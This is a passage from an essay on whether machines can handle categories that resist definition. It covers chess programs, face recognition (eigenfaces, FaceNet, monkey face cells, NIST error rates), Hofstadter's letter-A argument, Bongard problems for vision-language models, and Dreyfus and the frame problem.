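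The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The examples may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule that out. Still, world champions don't often improve from none out of 12 to five, and they described some of the ideas as new and "not natural". The result suggests that at least some of AlphaZero's skill consists of ideas that carry over from one position to another. Schut and colleagues mention move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, as an earlier sign of such knowledge.

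### The AI effect

Many AI researchers complain that people stop counting an ability as intelligence as soon as a machine has it, a tendency known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern in the field, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

Deep Blue is the usual example. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED called it "less a marvel of Artificial Intelligence than of engineering", because it owed its success to the number of positions it could consider each second. *A Self Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2004) likewise attributes the improvement in chess programs mainly to faster hardware and better-optimised software, and hardly at all to anything that deserved to be called artificial intelligence.

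The usual reply is that chess was a poor test. The people who chose it assumed that nothing could play well without a broad ability to think, and Deep Blue showed that they were wrong. If a school finds that pupils can pass its French exam by memorising twenty sentences, it should change the exam, even if some pupils have already passed. This kind of objection also predates Deep Blue, since Descartes argued centuries earlier that excelling at one task doesn't prove that something has a mind.

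Either side can be right, depending on why someone changed their mind. The objection that a program only searches very fast is fair for Deep Blue. It is weaker for AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish while examining almost 900 times fewer positions a second, and it hardly applies to a network that plays without looking ahead. Anyone who dismissed Deep Blue because it used brute force, and now dismisses these later programs just as firmly, needs a new reason. Knowing how a program works isn't a good one, because grandmasters would be no less intelligent if neuroscientists discovered exactly how their brains choose moves.

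Narrowness is a better reason to doubt that a chess program is intelligent. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's design can learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The AI researcher François Chollet draws a general distinction between skill at a task and intelligence, under which most of AlphaZero's achievement would count as skill. But this objection doesn't depend on chess being fully defined, since it would apply equally to a machine that could talk sensibly only about gardening.

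## Are faces a definable set?

"Recognising faces", the argument's other stock example, covers at least four tasks:

- Detection is telling whether a picture shows a face at all, as a camera does when it focuses on faces.
- Verification is checking whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does.
- Closed search is finding which person on a list a photograph shows, when that person is certain to be on the list.
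- Open search is the same job when the person may be missing from the list, so that "nobody here" can be the right answer.

A closed search is the only kind in which someone can list beforehand everyone who might appear. A school that wants to label its class photographs, for example, has a register containing every possible answer. But even the school can't list every possible photograph, since a pupil may arrive with a new haircut.

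The other three tasks are open. A detector may receive a picture of anything, and a passport gate may receive any traveller in the world. A police force that runs an open search can define who is on its list, but the strangers are simply everyone else, including people who haven't been born yet. (Researchers call the general problem of noticing that an item belongs to no known class open-set recognition.)

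### From ear lengths to eigenfaces

The first systems used measurements that people had chosen. According to *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (Turk and Pentland, 1991), a person using Bledsoe's 1966 system marked points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth on each photograph, and the computer compared the distances between them. A group at Bell Labs later used up to 21 features, including ear length and lip thickness, which people also had to judge by eye. Kanade's 1973 program was the first to automate every step.

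Rules like these can be stated, but they aren't the definition that the argument depends on, because "compare the distances between the eyes" is only useful to something that can already find eyes. In the early systems, people found the eyes, and they couldn't have written down how they did it.

Turk and Pentland let the computer work out its own features from a set of training photographs. Their method works like this:

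1. Treat each picture as a list of brightness values, one for each dot. A picture of 256 by 256 dots becomes 65,536 numbers.
2. Average the training faces, dot by dot, and subtract this average face from each of them.
3. Find the pattern that accounts for as much as possible of how the faces differ from the average. This is the first eigenface, and on a screen it looks like a ghostly face. The second eigenface accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on.
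4. Describe any face as the average plus a weighted sum of eigenfaces.

With seven eigenfaces, the number that Turk and Pentland often used, the description of a face x is

x ≈ m + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₇u₇

where m is the average face, the u's are the eigenfaces and the w's are the weights. To get a weight, the program multiplies x − m by the eigenface, dot by dot, and adds up the results. Seven weights then stand in for tens of thousands of brightness values.

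The program first rebuilds a new picture from the picture's weights and measures how far the result is from the original. Eigenfaces rebuild faces well and other images badly, so a large distance means that the picture doesn't show a face. In one illustration, the distances were 29.8 and 58.5 for two of the training faces and 5,217.4 for an image that looked nothing like a face. If the picture passes this test, the program finds the enrolled person whose weights are nearest to the picture's. It outputs that person's name if the distance between the weights is below a second threshold, and "unknown" otherwise.

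If several unknown pictures had similar weights, the program could also treat them as pictures of one new person and add that person to its list. So a crude method for handling people the machine had not been told about already existed in 1991.

Turk and Pentland tested the method on more than 2,500 images of 16 people. They trained it on one image of each person and made it name someone every time. It was right about 96% of the time when the lighting changed, 85% when the head was turned or tilted differently, and 64% when the size of the head in the picture changed. Tightening the threshold until every name it gave was right made the program answer "unknown" to 19%, 39% and 60% of the images respectively. Everyone in the images was enrolled, so all of those "unknown" answers were mistakes, and the test didn't measure how often the program would accept a stranger.

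Some of the program's success may not have come from faces. Turk and Pentland note that the background made up a significant part of the images it used, and a learned rule can pick up on the background as easily as on the face.

In earlier work, Sirovich and Kirby had found that about 40 components were enough to rebuild pictures of 115 white men with an error of around 2%. That is a short description, but it only approximates the faces of a narrow group under controlled conditions. In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, Hofstadter (1982) lists human faces, along with the letter A, among the categories that he thinks no finite recipe can capture.

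### Rules that nobody can state

Modern systems still turn a face into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, but they now use a neural network to do it. FaceNet, a network that Google researchers described in 2015, uses 128 numbers.

FaceNet's training used photographs in threes: two of one person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n). If f(a) is the embedding of photograph a, training adjusts the network until

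|f(a) − f(p)|² + α < |f(a) − f(n)|²

for as many threes as possible. In words, two photographs of the same person should end up closer together than photographs of different people, by at least a margin α. To verify a passport photograph, the system then measures the distance between two embeddings and accepts the pair if the distance is below a threshold.

That last step is a stated rule that fits in one line. All the difficulty is in f, a learned rule that, like the one for cat pictures, nobody can put into words. Nobody chose what the 128 outputs should measure, and there is no reason to expect any of them to measure the width of the nose.

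A face-recognition network can compare people who were not in its training data. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, identified units in such a network that respond selectively to particular identities, and found that these units also helped to distinguish faces that were new to the network. Training gives the network a general way to compare faces, and any list of known people is added later. This is why a bank can enrol a new customer from one photograph without retraining the network.

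### The code in monkeys' brains

Primate brains may do something similar. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded 205 neurons in the face patches of two macaques. Face patches are brain areas that respond much more to faces than to other things.

Chang and Tsao first built a space of faces from 200 photographs. They described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as its width and the position of its hairline, and 25 for its appearance once differences in shape had been removed. They then generated 2,000 artificial faces from this 50-dimensional space and showed each one to the monkeys several times, for 150 milliseconds each time.

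A simple equation described the neurons' responses fairly well:

r = c · f + c₀

Here f is the face's 50 numbers, c is the neuron's 50 weights, c₀ is a constant and r is the neuron's firing rate. Each neuron thus measures faces along one direction in the space, much as the eigenface program does when it calculates a weight.

Because the equation is simple, Chang and Tsao could run it backwards. They fitted the reverse calculation to 1,999 of the faces, used the neurons' responses to the remaining face to estimate its 50 numbers, and drew the result. The drawings strongly resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. When the researchers compared an estimate with 40 candidate faces, the nearest was the right one about 75% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing.

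The equation also predicts that a neuron's response won't change when a face changes at right angles to the neuron's direction. Chang and Tsao confirmed this by making faces that looked drastically different but drew the same response from a given neuron. No single neuron stood for a single person, and Scientific American's *How We Save Face* suggests this may explain how a brain could tell billions of people apart without billions of face cells.

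In a commentary on the paper, the psychologists Rossion and Taubert (2017) argue that we can learn little from it about how humans recognise each other. Monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell individual monkey faces apart in the laboratory and, unlike people, they don't seem to get worse when the faces are upside down. Damage to the region that contains most of these neurons has only a small effect on monkeys' recognition of individuals. Rossion and Taubert also ask whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have worked just as well. They rightly point out that a researcher may be able to decode spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex even though the monkey doesn't understand them. The artificial faces also came from the same space that the researchers used for decoding, so the reconstructions couldn't show what the neurons do with features that the space leaves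 out.

A more recent experiment from Tsao's laboratory partly answers the question about fruit. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 photographs of real faces and 1,392 of other objects. At first the face cells used one code for all the images, which mainly separated faces from other objects. About a tenth of a second after a face appeared, the cells switched together to a different code that was better for telling faces apart. The switch took less than 20 milliseconds, and objects didn't cause it. In one face patch, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their preferences along the main dimensions. So these cells do treat faces specially, and the monkey's brain seems to detect a face before identifying it, as the eigenface program did.

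### How often machines get faces wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face-recognition programs that developers submit. For verification, it usually sets each program's threshold so that the program wrongly matches only one in a million pairs of photographs of different people. It then counts how many pairs showing the same person the program fails to match.

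Neurotechnology, a company that makes face-recognition programs, reports that the best program in an older round of tests failed to match 0.06% of genuine pairs of visa photographs. Border photographs are harder, but even middling programs now do well on them. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in NIST's March 2026 results, the program ranked 112th of more than 350 failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs.

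A false-match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, and for a passport gate it nearly is. Open search is different, because the program compares one photograph with everyone in the gallery, as researchers call the list of enrolled people. Suppose the gallery holds a million people and the person in the photograph isn't one of them. The chance of getting through a single comparison without a false match is 0.999999. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

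1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

so the program would wrongly put a name to about 63% of strangers.

Real comparisons aren't quite independent. A blurred photograph may resemble hundreds of people in the gallery, while a sharp one resembles nobody. The average is still one false match per search, but if the false matches cluster in some searches, more searches will have none. The share of searches with a false match then falls below 63%, though it is still far too high to be useful. With a gallery of 12 million, the same calculation gives a false match almost every time. To match only 0.3% of strangers to someone in a gallery that size, a program would need a false-match rate of about one in four billion.

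The best programs can do something like this. According to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the best program in NIST's March 2023 results searched a gallery of 12 million, wrongly matched 0.3% of strangers to someone in it, and missed 0.12% of the people enrolled. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% while wrongly matching 0.1% of strangers. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says that its newest program makes over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 program when searching for border photographs in a gallery of visa photographs.

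A small error rate can still produce many mistakes. If a million travellers who aren't on a watchlist walk past a camera, a program that wrongly matches 0.1% of them to it will raise a thousand false alarms.

Some of NIST's tests don't require programs to reject strangers. In the tests NIST calls investigation, the program has no threshold and returns its best candidates for a person to check, so it never answers "nobody". Neurotechnology reports one such result for photographs taken from the side, which programs had to match against 1.6 million people photographed mostly from the front. The best program failed to put the right person first in 5.17% of searches. When programs also had to reject nearly all strangers, the lowest miss rate was 5.89%. For the best programs, then, having to reject strangers raised the miss rate much less than the change of angle did.

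### Inputs that strain the rule

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that the lowest error rates come from mostly excellent mugshots of people who cooperated with the photographer. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the remaining errors were largely due to ageing, injury and poor images. For at least 5% of images, true matches scored too low to be distinguished from false ones.

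Masks tested face recognition programs on a change that their designers hadn't prepared for. In 2020 NIST drew masks digitally onto photographs and gave them to programs that developers had submitted before the COVID-19 pandemic. The best programs missed about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with them, while many otherwise competent programs missed between 20% and 50% with masks. So the rule that the best networks had learned became much less reliable with half the face hidden, but it still worked for most pairs. Developers soon began designing programs for masked faces, and Neurotechnology mentions a later NIST ranking of 319 programs on such faces.

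People aren't a very high standard for matching strangers' faces. In 2018 P. Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues gave people and programs 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked how likely each pair was to show the same person. The score was the chance that a pair showing the same person was rated higher than a pair showing different people, so guessing would score 0.5. The median student scored 0.68, the median forensic face examiner 0.93 and the best program 0.96. People are much better with faces they know, and *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* cites an estimate that they know about 5,000 each.

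Detecting a face raises a different problem from identifying whose it is, because sometimes the right answer is unclear. NIST (2021) removed some images from its tests that should never have been there, and every program's miss rate fell. Some of them were tattoos of faces, faces printed on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Finding a face on a T-shirt is a mistake if the police are looking for the wearer, but correct if someone is looking for T-shirts with faces on them.

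Brains have borderline cases too. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, human and monkey faces reliably made the monkeys' cells switch codes, dog faces did so to varying degrees, and objects that happen to look like faces had a weaker effect. In the study of caricatures, extremely exaggerated faces activated areas of the human brain that normally respond to objects.

Synthetic faces cause no trouble for face detection, since they look exactly like faces. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) asked people to tell computer-generated faces from photographs of real ones, and participants were right 48% of the time, slightly below chance. But a synthetic face belongs to no one, so a program that searches a gallery for it should always return no match, however closely the face resembles someone enrolled.

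### How far faces resemble chess moves

A face recogniser at a passport gate applies a rule that was complete before the traveller arrived. In this respect it is like a program that checks whether a chess move is legal. Faces also vary regularly enough that a few dozen numbers capture most of the differences, so the rule can be short enough to run on an ordinary computer.

Unlike the rules of chess, however, a face recogniser can be wrong. Two photographs show the same person if the same person stood in front of the camera both times, regardless of the result any rule about faces produces. A recogniser may be unable to tell identical twins apart, and so may their teachers, but the twins are still two people. Even a perfect description of every face would therefore not define who is who.

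The threshold has no counterpart in chess either, because the rules settle whether a bishop's move is legal. If an airport lowers the threshold, it stops fewer strangers but lets more wanted people through, so it has to decide which mistake is worse.

Step 1 of the argument treats recognising faces as a task that a person can define completely beforehand. This is closest to true for a closed search among 16 people in one laboratory. It is false for the open searches that machines now perform well, because a network can tell apart people born after its training ended, using a rule that its designers couldn't have given it. But the network can only handle new examples of a familiar kind of thing, and its output for a chair would be useless.

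## Can any rule capture an everyday category such as the letter A?

Letters are even harder to define than human faces, because type designers keep inventing new shapes for them, while nobody designs faces.

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote Metafont, a system that draws letters by following programs. He explained the idea in "The Concept of a Meta-Font" (Visible Language, 1982). To draw a lower-case h, for example, a program moves an imaginary pen through five points: the two ends of the tall left stem, the two ends of the short right stem, and the top of the arch that joins them. The positions of the points and the width of the pen depend on parameters, numbers the user can change.

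Knuth's own design, Computer Modern Roman, has 28 parameters that affect the shapes of its letters. Some are obvious, such as the slant, the thickness of the stems and the length of the serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters). A stranger one is the square root of 2, which the program uses to draw curves. Setting it below its true value makes round letters squarer. To show the range, Knuth printed Psalm 23 with a different font for each of its 593 letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The fonts change in 592 equal steps from an old-fashioned typeface to a very modern one, so neighbouring letters look alike even though the first and last lines look centuries apart.

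Knuth also wondered in passing whether anybody needs a font a quarter of the way from Baskerville to Helvetica, two typefaces from different centuries.

### Every A and nothing else

Hofstadter replied to that remark at length later the same year. A program can blend two typefaces only if one set of parameters, which Hofstadter calls knobs, describes both, and only if every setting in between also gives a proper letter. Knuth had built his knobs around a single typeface, Monotype Modern, and the styles at the two ends of the psalm came from adjusting those knobs, not from blending two separate typefaces. If a machine could blend *any* two typefaces, all typefaces would have to share a single set of knobs. There would then be a universal A-machine, with a setting for every possible A.

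Such a machine would have to be complete, meaning that it can produce every A, and consistent, meaning that it never produces anything else. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that prints every pattern of black and white dots, on larger and larger grids, will eventually print every A, but also every other letter and picture. A program that only changes the width of one A's crossbar produces infinitely many A's and nothing else, but it misses nearly all other A's. Even a huge output can be far from complete. Knuth mentions a score by Mozart that players can turn into 759,499,667,966,482 different waltzes, which do not include "The Blue Danube".

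Hofstadter argues that no finite set of knobs achieves both, and his best example is Shatter, a typeface that looks like Helvetica Medium Italic broken up like smashed glass. Someone describing Helvetica would include knobs for the slant and the thickness of the stems, but nobody would think of one for how badly the letter is smashed. Once people have seen Shatter, they can easily add that knob, and it would work on Baskerville too. But designers also made Helvetica Rounded and Helvetican Flair, which need more knobs. Hofstadter compares the problem to a Nobel lecture, where a sensible winner wouldn't give thanks for "my first Nobel Prize" because nobody thinks of counting a person's prizes until there are two.

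A's don't seem to share a shape. Some people suggest that every A is closed at the top and open at the bottom. Hofstadter prints 56 capital A's from a catalogue, and the one in the typeface Stop seems to break both conditions.

### What Hofstadter did and didn't claim

Hofstadter says the same of chairs, waltzes and human faces. The eigenface method illustrates what a machine for generating faces might be like. Its seven weights work like knobs, and turning them produces many faces. But it can't produce every face exactly, and extreme settings produce smears that aren't faces.

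Hofstadter describes such categories as productive sets. Any program that lists only members of a productive set misses at least one, which can be computed from the program. He calls this a metaphor and says that nobody can prove it mathematically. Taken literally, it would be false for letters on a grid of fixed size, because such a grid allows only finitely many patterns. Hofstadter later used such a grid in his own research. *Letter Spirit* (Hofstadter and McGraw, 1993) builds letters from 56 short line segments, each either on or off. That allows about 72 quadrillion patterns, so a complete list of the A's exists, provided that each pattern definitely is or isn't an A.

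That proviso is the main difficulty. On the same grid, changing one segment at a time can turn an e into a z and then into an a, and readers may well disagree about where one letter ends and the next begins. Hofstadter replies that mathematical truth has blurred edges too, since mathematicians disagree about statements such as the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections. But the simplest productive sets, such as the numbers outside K, have no blurred edges. The metaphor conveys well that new A's will keep appearing, but it also suggests that every shape either is or isn't an A, which may not be true of some shapes.

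Hofstadter's claim applies to human designers as well as machines. He says that no finite entity, whether "inanimate mechanism or animate organism", can produce all possible A's and nothing else. Zender (2026), in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, an editorial that introduces a reprint of the reply, praises Hofstadter for making clear that machines are limited by being machines. That goes further than Hofstadter, who thought that a program could design typefaces and would have its own taste, which would often surprise its programmers.

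Hofstadter sketched how a program might recognize letters. It would use what he calls roles, such as "crossbar" and "post", instead of fixed parts. Each role has several tests, and a stroke fills the role if its combined score on them is above a threshold. The program would also weigh letters against each other, so a shape is an h partly because it isn't a k. The Letter Spirit project set out to build such a program, which would take one or more letters in a new style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. But a scored test with a threshold is still a rule that a computer can follow. Hofstadter was rejecting one kind of rule, a fixed list of geometric measurements, in favor of a more flexible kind.

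### Are some categories closed?

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson objected to Hofstadter's argument in a short response, which Visible Language printed in 1983 with Hofstadter's answer and a letter from Knuth. Knuth wrote that he had never meant that all typefaces could usefully be combined in one design, and that nobody should expect good letters from every setting of the parameters. The dispute was therefore between Hofstadter and Sampson, since Knuth was not defending the universal A-machine.

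Sampson agreed that categories such as "chair" and "waltz" are often open-ended, meaning that nobody can foresee all their future members. But he thought that others are closed. Though there are infinitely many colours, for example, they all lie within limits set by light and the human eye, and nobody will ever invent a new kind of colour. He added that it's often hard to tell which kind a category is.

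Sampson suspected that book type, the plain kind used for long texts, might be closed. All 56 of Hofstadter's A's came from display faces, which designers often draw for visual effect, and Sampson denied that some of them were A's at all. In a book face, he argued, someone who has seen the P has a very good idea of what the D, H and T look like. He therefore proposed a research project to find a finite set of variables that generates every book face, including faces that nobody considered when choosing the variables. If Hofstadter is right, each new face will require more variables and the project will fail, but Sampson saw no good reason to assume this in advance.

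Hofstadter replied that the boundary between book and display type is unclear. Sampson had called Helvetica a book face, but Hofstadter said people almost always think of it as a display face. The same designers draw both kinds, and in a plain face they put their inventions into small details, such as how a stroke ends or changes width. Optima looks so simple that people think they could work out the whole alphabet from one letter, but Hermann Zapf, one of the world's leading type designers, took seven years to design it. Nobody in the 1930s could see the ideas behind Helvetica, although there were already thousands of typefaces to study.

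Zapf's seven years are weak evidence that book type is open-ended. The rules of chess never change, but learning to find good moves takes years, and a closed set of typefaces could be just as hard to search. Helvetica is better evidence, but a surprising typeface may still be an untried combination of existing parameter values. Knuth said he kept finding attractive settings of Computer Modern that he hadn't anticipated when he designed it.

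Sampson's project has a different weakness. He allowed it to leave out "pathological" letters, and if it can exclude any letter that its variables miss, it can't fail. His example of a pathological letter was the r in the original version of the typeface Cheltenham, which sticks up above the other small letters even though nothing else in the typeface accounts for it.

### Games, cats and gold

Sampson thought the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had made the case for open-ended categories more clearly than any comparison with Gödel could. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common, and tells readers to look rather than assume there must be something. Many games have a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win anything, and patience has no opponent. Chess and tennis both take skill, though of very different kinds,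 and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Games are linked by many overlapping similarities rather than one shared feature. Wittgenstein calls these similarities family resemblances, after the build, eye colour and walk that various members of a family share.

A rule can allow for overlapping similarities. For example, it could classify anything with at least four of seven listed features as a game, much as Hofstadter's roles add up the results of several tests. So family resemblance alone doesn't make a category impossible to define.

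Friedrich Waismann, who had worked closely with Wittgenstein in Vienna, described a problem that is harder to avoid. In "Verifiability" (1945), he imagines a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He also imagines a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Our use of the words "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle what to call these things, because nobody had such cases in mind.

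Waismann calls this open texture and distinguishes it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people are already unsure which ordinary piles of sand count as heaps, and a more exact rule could fix that. People may have no trouble applying "gold" today, but no rule can cover every case that might turn up. Mathematical ideas don't have open texture. The lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely, so no later discovery can add to the description. The same is true of legal chess moves, but letters and chairs have open texture, as gold does.

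Open texture gives a clear sense to the idea of input that no advance definition covers. But it affects people as well as machines, because the word's meaning is itself incomplete. When beanbag chairs went on sale in the late 1960s, they had no legs, frame or fixed shape. The earlier use of "chair" didn't settle whether they were chairs, and people began to call them that. A machine that had learned the word from older pictures might well not have classified them as chairs, but it wouldn't have missed a fact that people already knew.

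### Recognising without defining

A program could recognise the letter A even if nobody can define it. Programs already use learned rules to recognise cats and faces, which nobody has defined. People have similar abilities: Wittgenstein points out that someone can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to describe the sound.

If a program could tell A's from everything else without ever making a mistake, we could run it on the output of the program that prints every pattern of dots and keep only the patterns it accepts. The two programs together would be a complete and consistent A-machine. So if Hofstadter is right that no such machine is possible, no perfect recogniser is possible either. But his claim also covers people, who read well without being perfect recognisers. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do has passed any reasonable test of recognising A's, even if it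 will never recognise them all.

### Unusual letters

Machines have been good at reading distorted letters for more than a decade. In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google described a neural network that read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Websites used these images of warped text to keep programs out, assuming that only people could read them. Unlike Shatter, which was a new kind of distortion, the puzzles gave the network new examples of a familiar kind, because a program had warped the text.

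Recent models are much worse at recognizing the style of a letter. *Texture or Semantics?* (2025) tested 13 vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, on 15 common typefaces. All did poorly at telling the typefaces apart, and the words in the image strongly affected their answers.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) introduces FontBench, a test that separates seeing type from reading it. The images differ only in their typographic settings, and each comes with four multiple-choice questions about those settings. Guessing would score 25%.

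Hofstadter had already distinguished the question of what all A's have in common from the question of what all the letters of a single typeface have in common. Models that read text fluently but can't name a common typeface have made much more progress on the first question than on the second.

A neural network that draws letters also has a finite set of knobs, which stop changing when training ends. But nobody chose them by trying to foresee what designers might do, and none of them has to represent a feature such as the height of a crossbar. To find out whether the knobs cover a typeface like Shatter, researchers could train a network only on typefaces older than Shatter, then see whether it can read Shatter and whether it ever draws anything as surprising.

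### Bongard problems

People can recognize the letter A but can't state a rule for it. Bongard problems, by contrast, each have a short rule that the solver has to find. Mikhail Bongard published 100 of them in a book on pattern recognition. Each has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the rule is what distinguishes the two groups. In problem 8, for example, the shapes in one group are all at the right of their frames, and those in the other are all at the left. Some problems require the solver to notice a feature that has no ready name. In problem 19, each shape has a narrow "neck", which is horizontal in one group and vertical in the other.

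Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave all 100 problems to eight vision-language models, three times each. OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 43 on average. It got 57 when it could choose from a list of all 100 solutions, and 91 when it had only ten options. The researchers also gave 99 of the problems to 20 people. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, report that these people solved about 47 on average and the best five about 63.

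The project's web page, also called *Bongard in Wonderland*, reports that the newer models o3 and GPT-5 solved 53 and 64 of the 100 problems, respectively. GPT-5 solved about as many as the best five people, but it still failed on some problems that people find trivial, including problem 8.

Langenfeld and colleagues improved the performance of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by having it test its guesses. The model proposes several rules and tries to turn each one into a short program that sorts the drawings. For a rule such as "elongated or compact", it can write a program that measures how round a shape is, but it can't easily guess the cutoff between the two groups. The system therefore searches for the cutoff that sorts the examples best. If no program gets at least 90% of the examples right, the model falls back on reasoning in words. The method raised the model's score from 44 problems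 to 51. The successful programs combine a stated rule with a number learned from examples, and a knob on Knuth's machine might be set in the same way.

The models may have memorized some answers, since the problems are decades old and their solutions are online. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides. With the rule provided, Claude sorted 83.5% of the drawings correctly before the swap and 83.8% after. This check is weak, because a model that had memorized what distinguishes the two groups could still apply it after a swap.

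New problems are a better safeguard. Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*, used a program to generate 108,797 of them from 62 basic rules, such as having more outlined shapes than filled ones. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol without any training on these problems:

| Task | Main test | New combinations of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule from a list | 69% | 84% |
| State the rule in its own words | 21% | 5% |
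| Write a program that draws scenes to fit a given rule | 85% | 83% |

A small language model graded the stated rules, and it agreed with human graders 94% of the time on a sample. It compared each answer with the intended rule, so it may have marked down other rules that also separated the pictures. GPT-6-Sol was much better at applying a rule than at finding one, and the gap is probably too large for the grading to explain. This gives some support to the view that machines are at their best when someone else supplies the definition.

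Results on photographs count against that view. In Bongard-OpenWorld, the solver sees two groups of real photographs, separated by a concept that can be almost anything, and has to say which group a new photograph belongs to. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that eight models did better on photographs than on Bongard's drawings. Vaishnav and Tammet (2025), in *Cognitive Paradigms for Evaluating VLMs on Visual Reasoning Task*, tried several ways of prompting models on the photographs, including one that first breaks each picture into its components. With that method, GPT-4o scored 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for people, according to a table in HyperAI's *Visual Reasoning On Bongard Openworld*.

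On Bongard's drawings, by contrast, Langenfeld and colleagues found that GPT-4o sorted only 77.5% correctly, even though they had told it the rule. The two tests differ in their details, and models see far more photographs than line drawings in training. Still, GPT-4o did worse on simple shapes with a stated rule than on photographs of everyday life without one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if machines could handle only what people can define.

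## Does open-ended input defeat machines in principle?

A machine could do well on every photograph anyone has tried and still face a limit that no amount of training would remove. Dreyfus and Keller both argued that such a limit exists. In 1965, Dreyfus argued that everyday life contains too many possibly relevant facts for any digital computer to handle. Keller (2025), in *Creativistic Philosophy*, a series of essays on the limits of computation, used a mathematical proof to argue that every program has blind spots.

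### Dreyfus at the races

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four kinds and made a separate forecast for each. He thought AI researchers were wrong to treat intelligence as a single scale on which their programs had already begun to make progress.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Yes |
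| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Riddles, ordinary language, everyday problems | No |

In associationistic activities, meaning and context don't matter, as when a dictionary program replaces each word with its entry in another language. Formal activities have exact rules, and in the simple ones a computer can check every possibility far enough ahead. In non-formal activities, the right action depends on unstated circumstances, and people learn from examples instead of rules.

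Dreyfus's objection to chess programs was only practical, but he wanted his objection to non-formal activities to hold in principle:

1. A digital computer works only on separate, unambiguous pieces of information.
2. In a completely defined system such as chess, a finite number of concepts fixes every possible combination, so a programmer can supply everything that might matter.
3. In daily life any fact might matter, and nobody can list all such facts.
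4. A machine that examines every possibly relevant fact never finishes. One that leaves some out will sometimes fail where an intelligent person succeeds.

His example was betting on horses. The horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough to go on, and he granted that a machine restricted to these might beat an average tipster. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. He thought people cope by keeping such possibilities on the "fringes of consciousness", without examining them one by one.

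Allen Newell suggested that a chess program could consider some moves at random, so that no move was permanently excluded. Dreyfus replied that this wouldn't help a machine bet on horse races. To pick an overlooked fact at random, the machine would need a list of facts or a routine that could reach every class of fact, and he thought nobody could provide either.

Strictly speaking, such a routine exists for any fact that can be put into words. A program can print every string of letters and spaces in order of length, and it will eventually print "the horse is allergic to goldenrod". But there are more than 10^48 strings of that length, more than there are legal chess positions, and nearly all the strings are gibberish. The routine takes too long to be useful to a gambler, just as the full table takes too long to be useful to a chess player. So step 3 looks more like a practical objection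 than Dreyfus intended.

Another of Dreyfus's arguments doesn't depend on counting facts. Before a program can solve a vague problem, something has to decide which facts and operations are essential. A planning program could do this, but it would need its own way to tell what is essential. Unless a programmer supplies one, it needs another planning program, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have needs, which can start as a vague unease. Someone might feel restless, open a window without having defined a goal, and only then realise that they wanted fresh air.

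### The frame problem

The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a narrower form of the difficulty a few years later. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes their "frame problem" as the problem of dealing efficiently with facts that an action does not change. When a robot moves a cup, the cup's position changes, but the colour of the walls and the day of the week stay the same. A program that reasons from explicit statements needs some basis for concluding that these facts stay the same, and almost every action leaves far more facts unchanged than it changes.

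The philosopher Daniel Dennett widened the problem with a story about robots. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, without working out that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after that robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, is still outside the room ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

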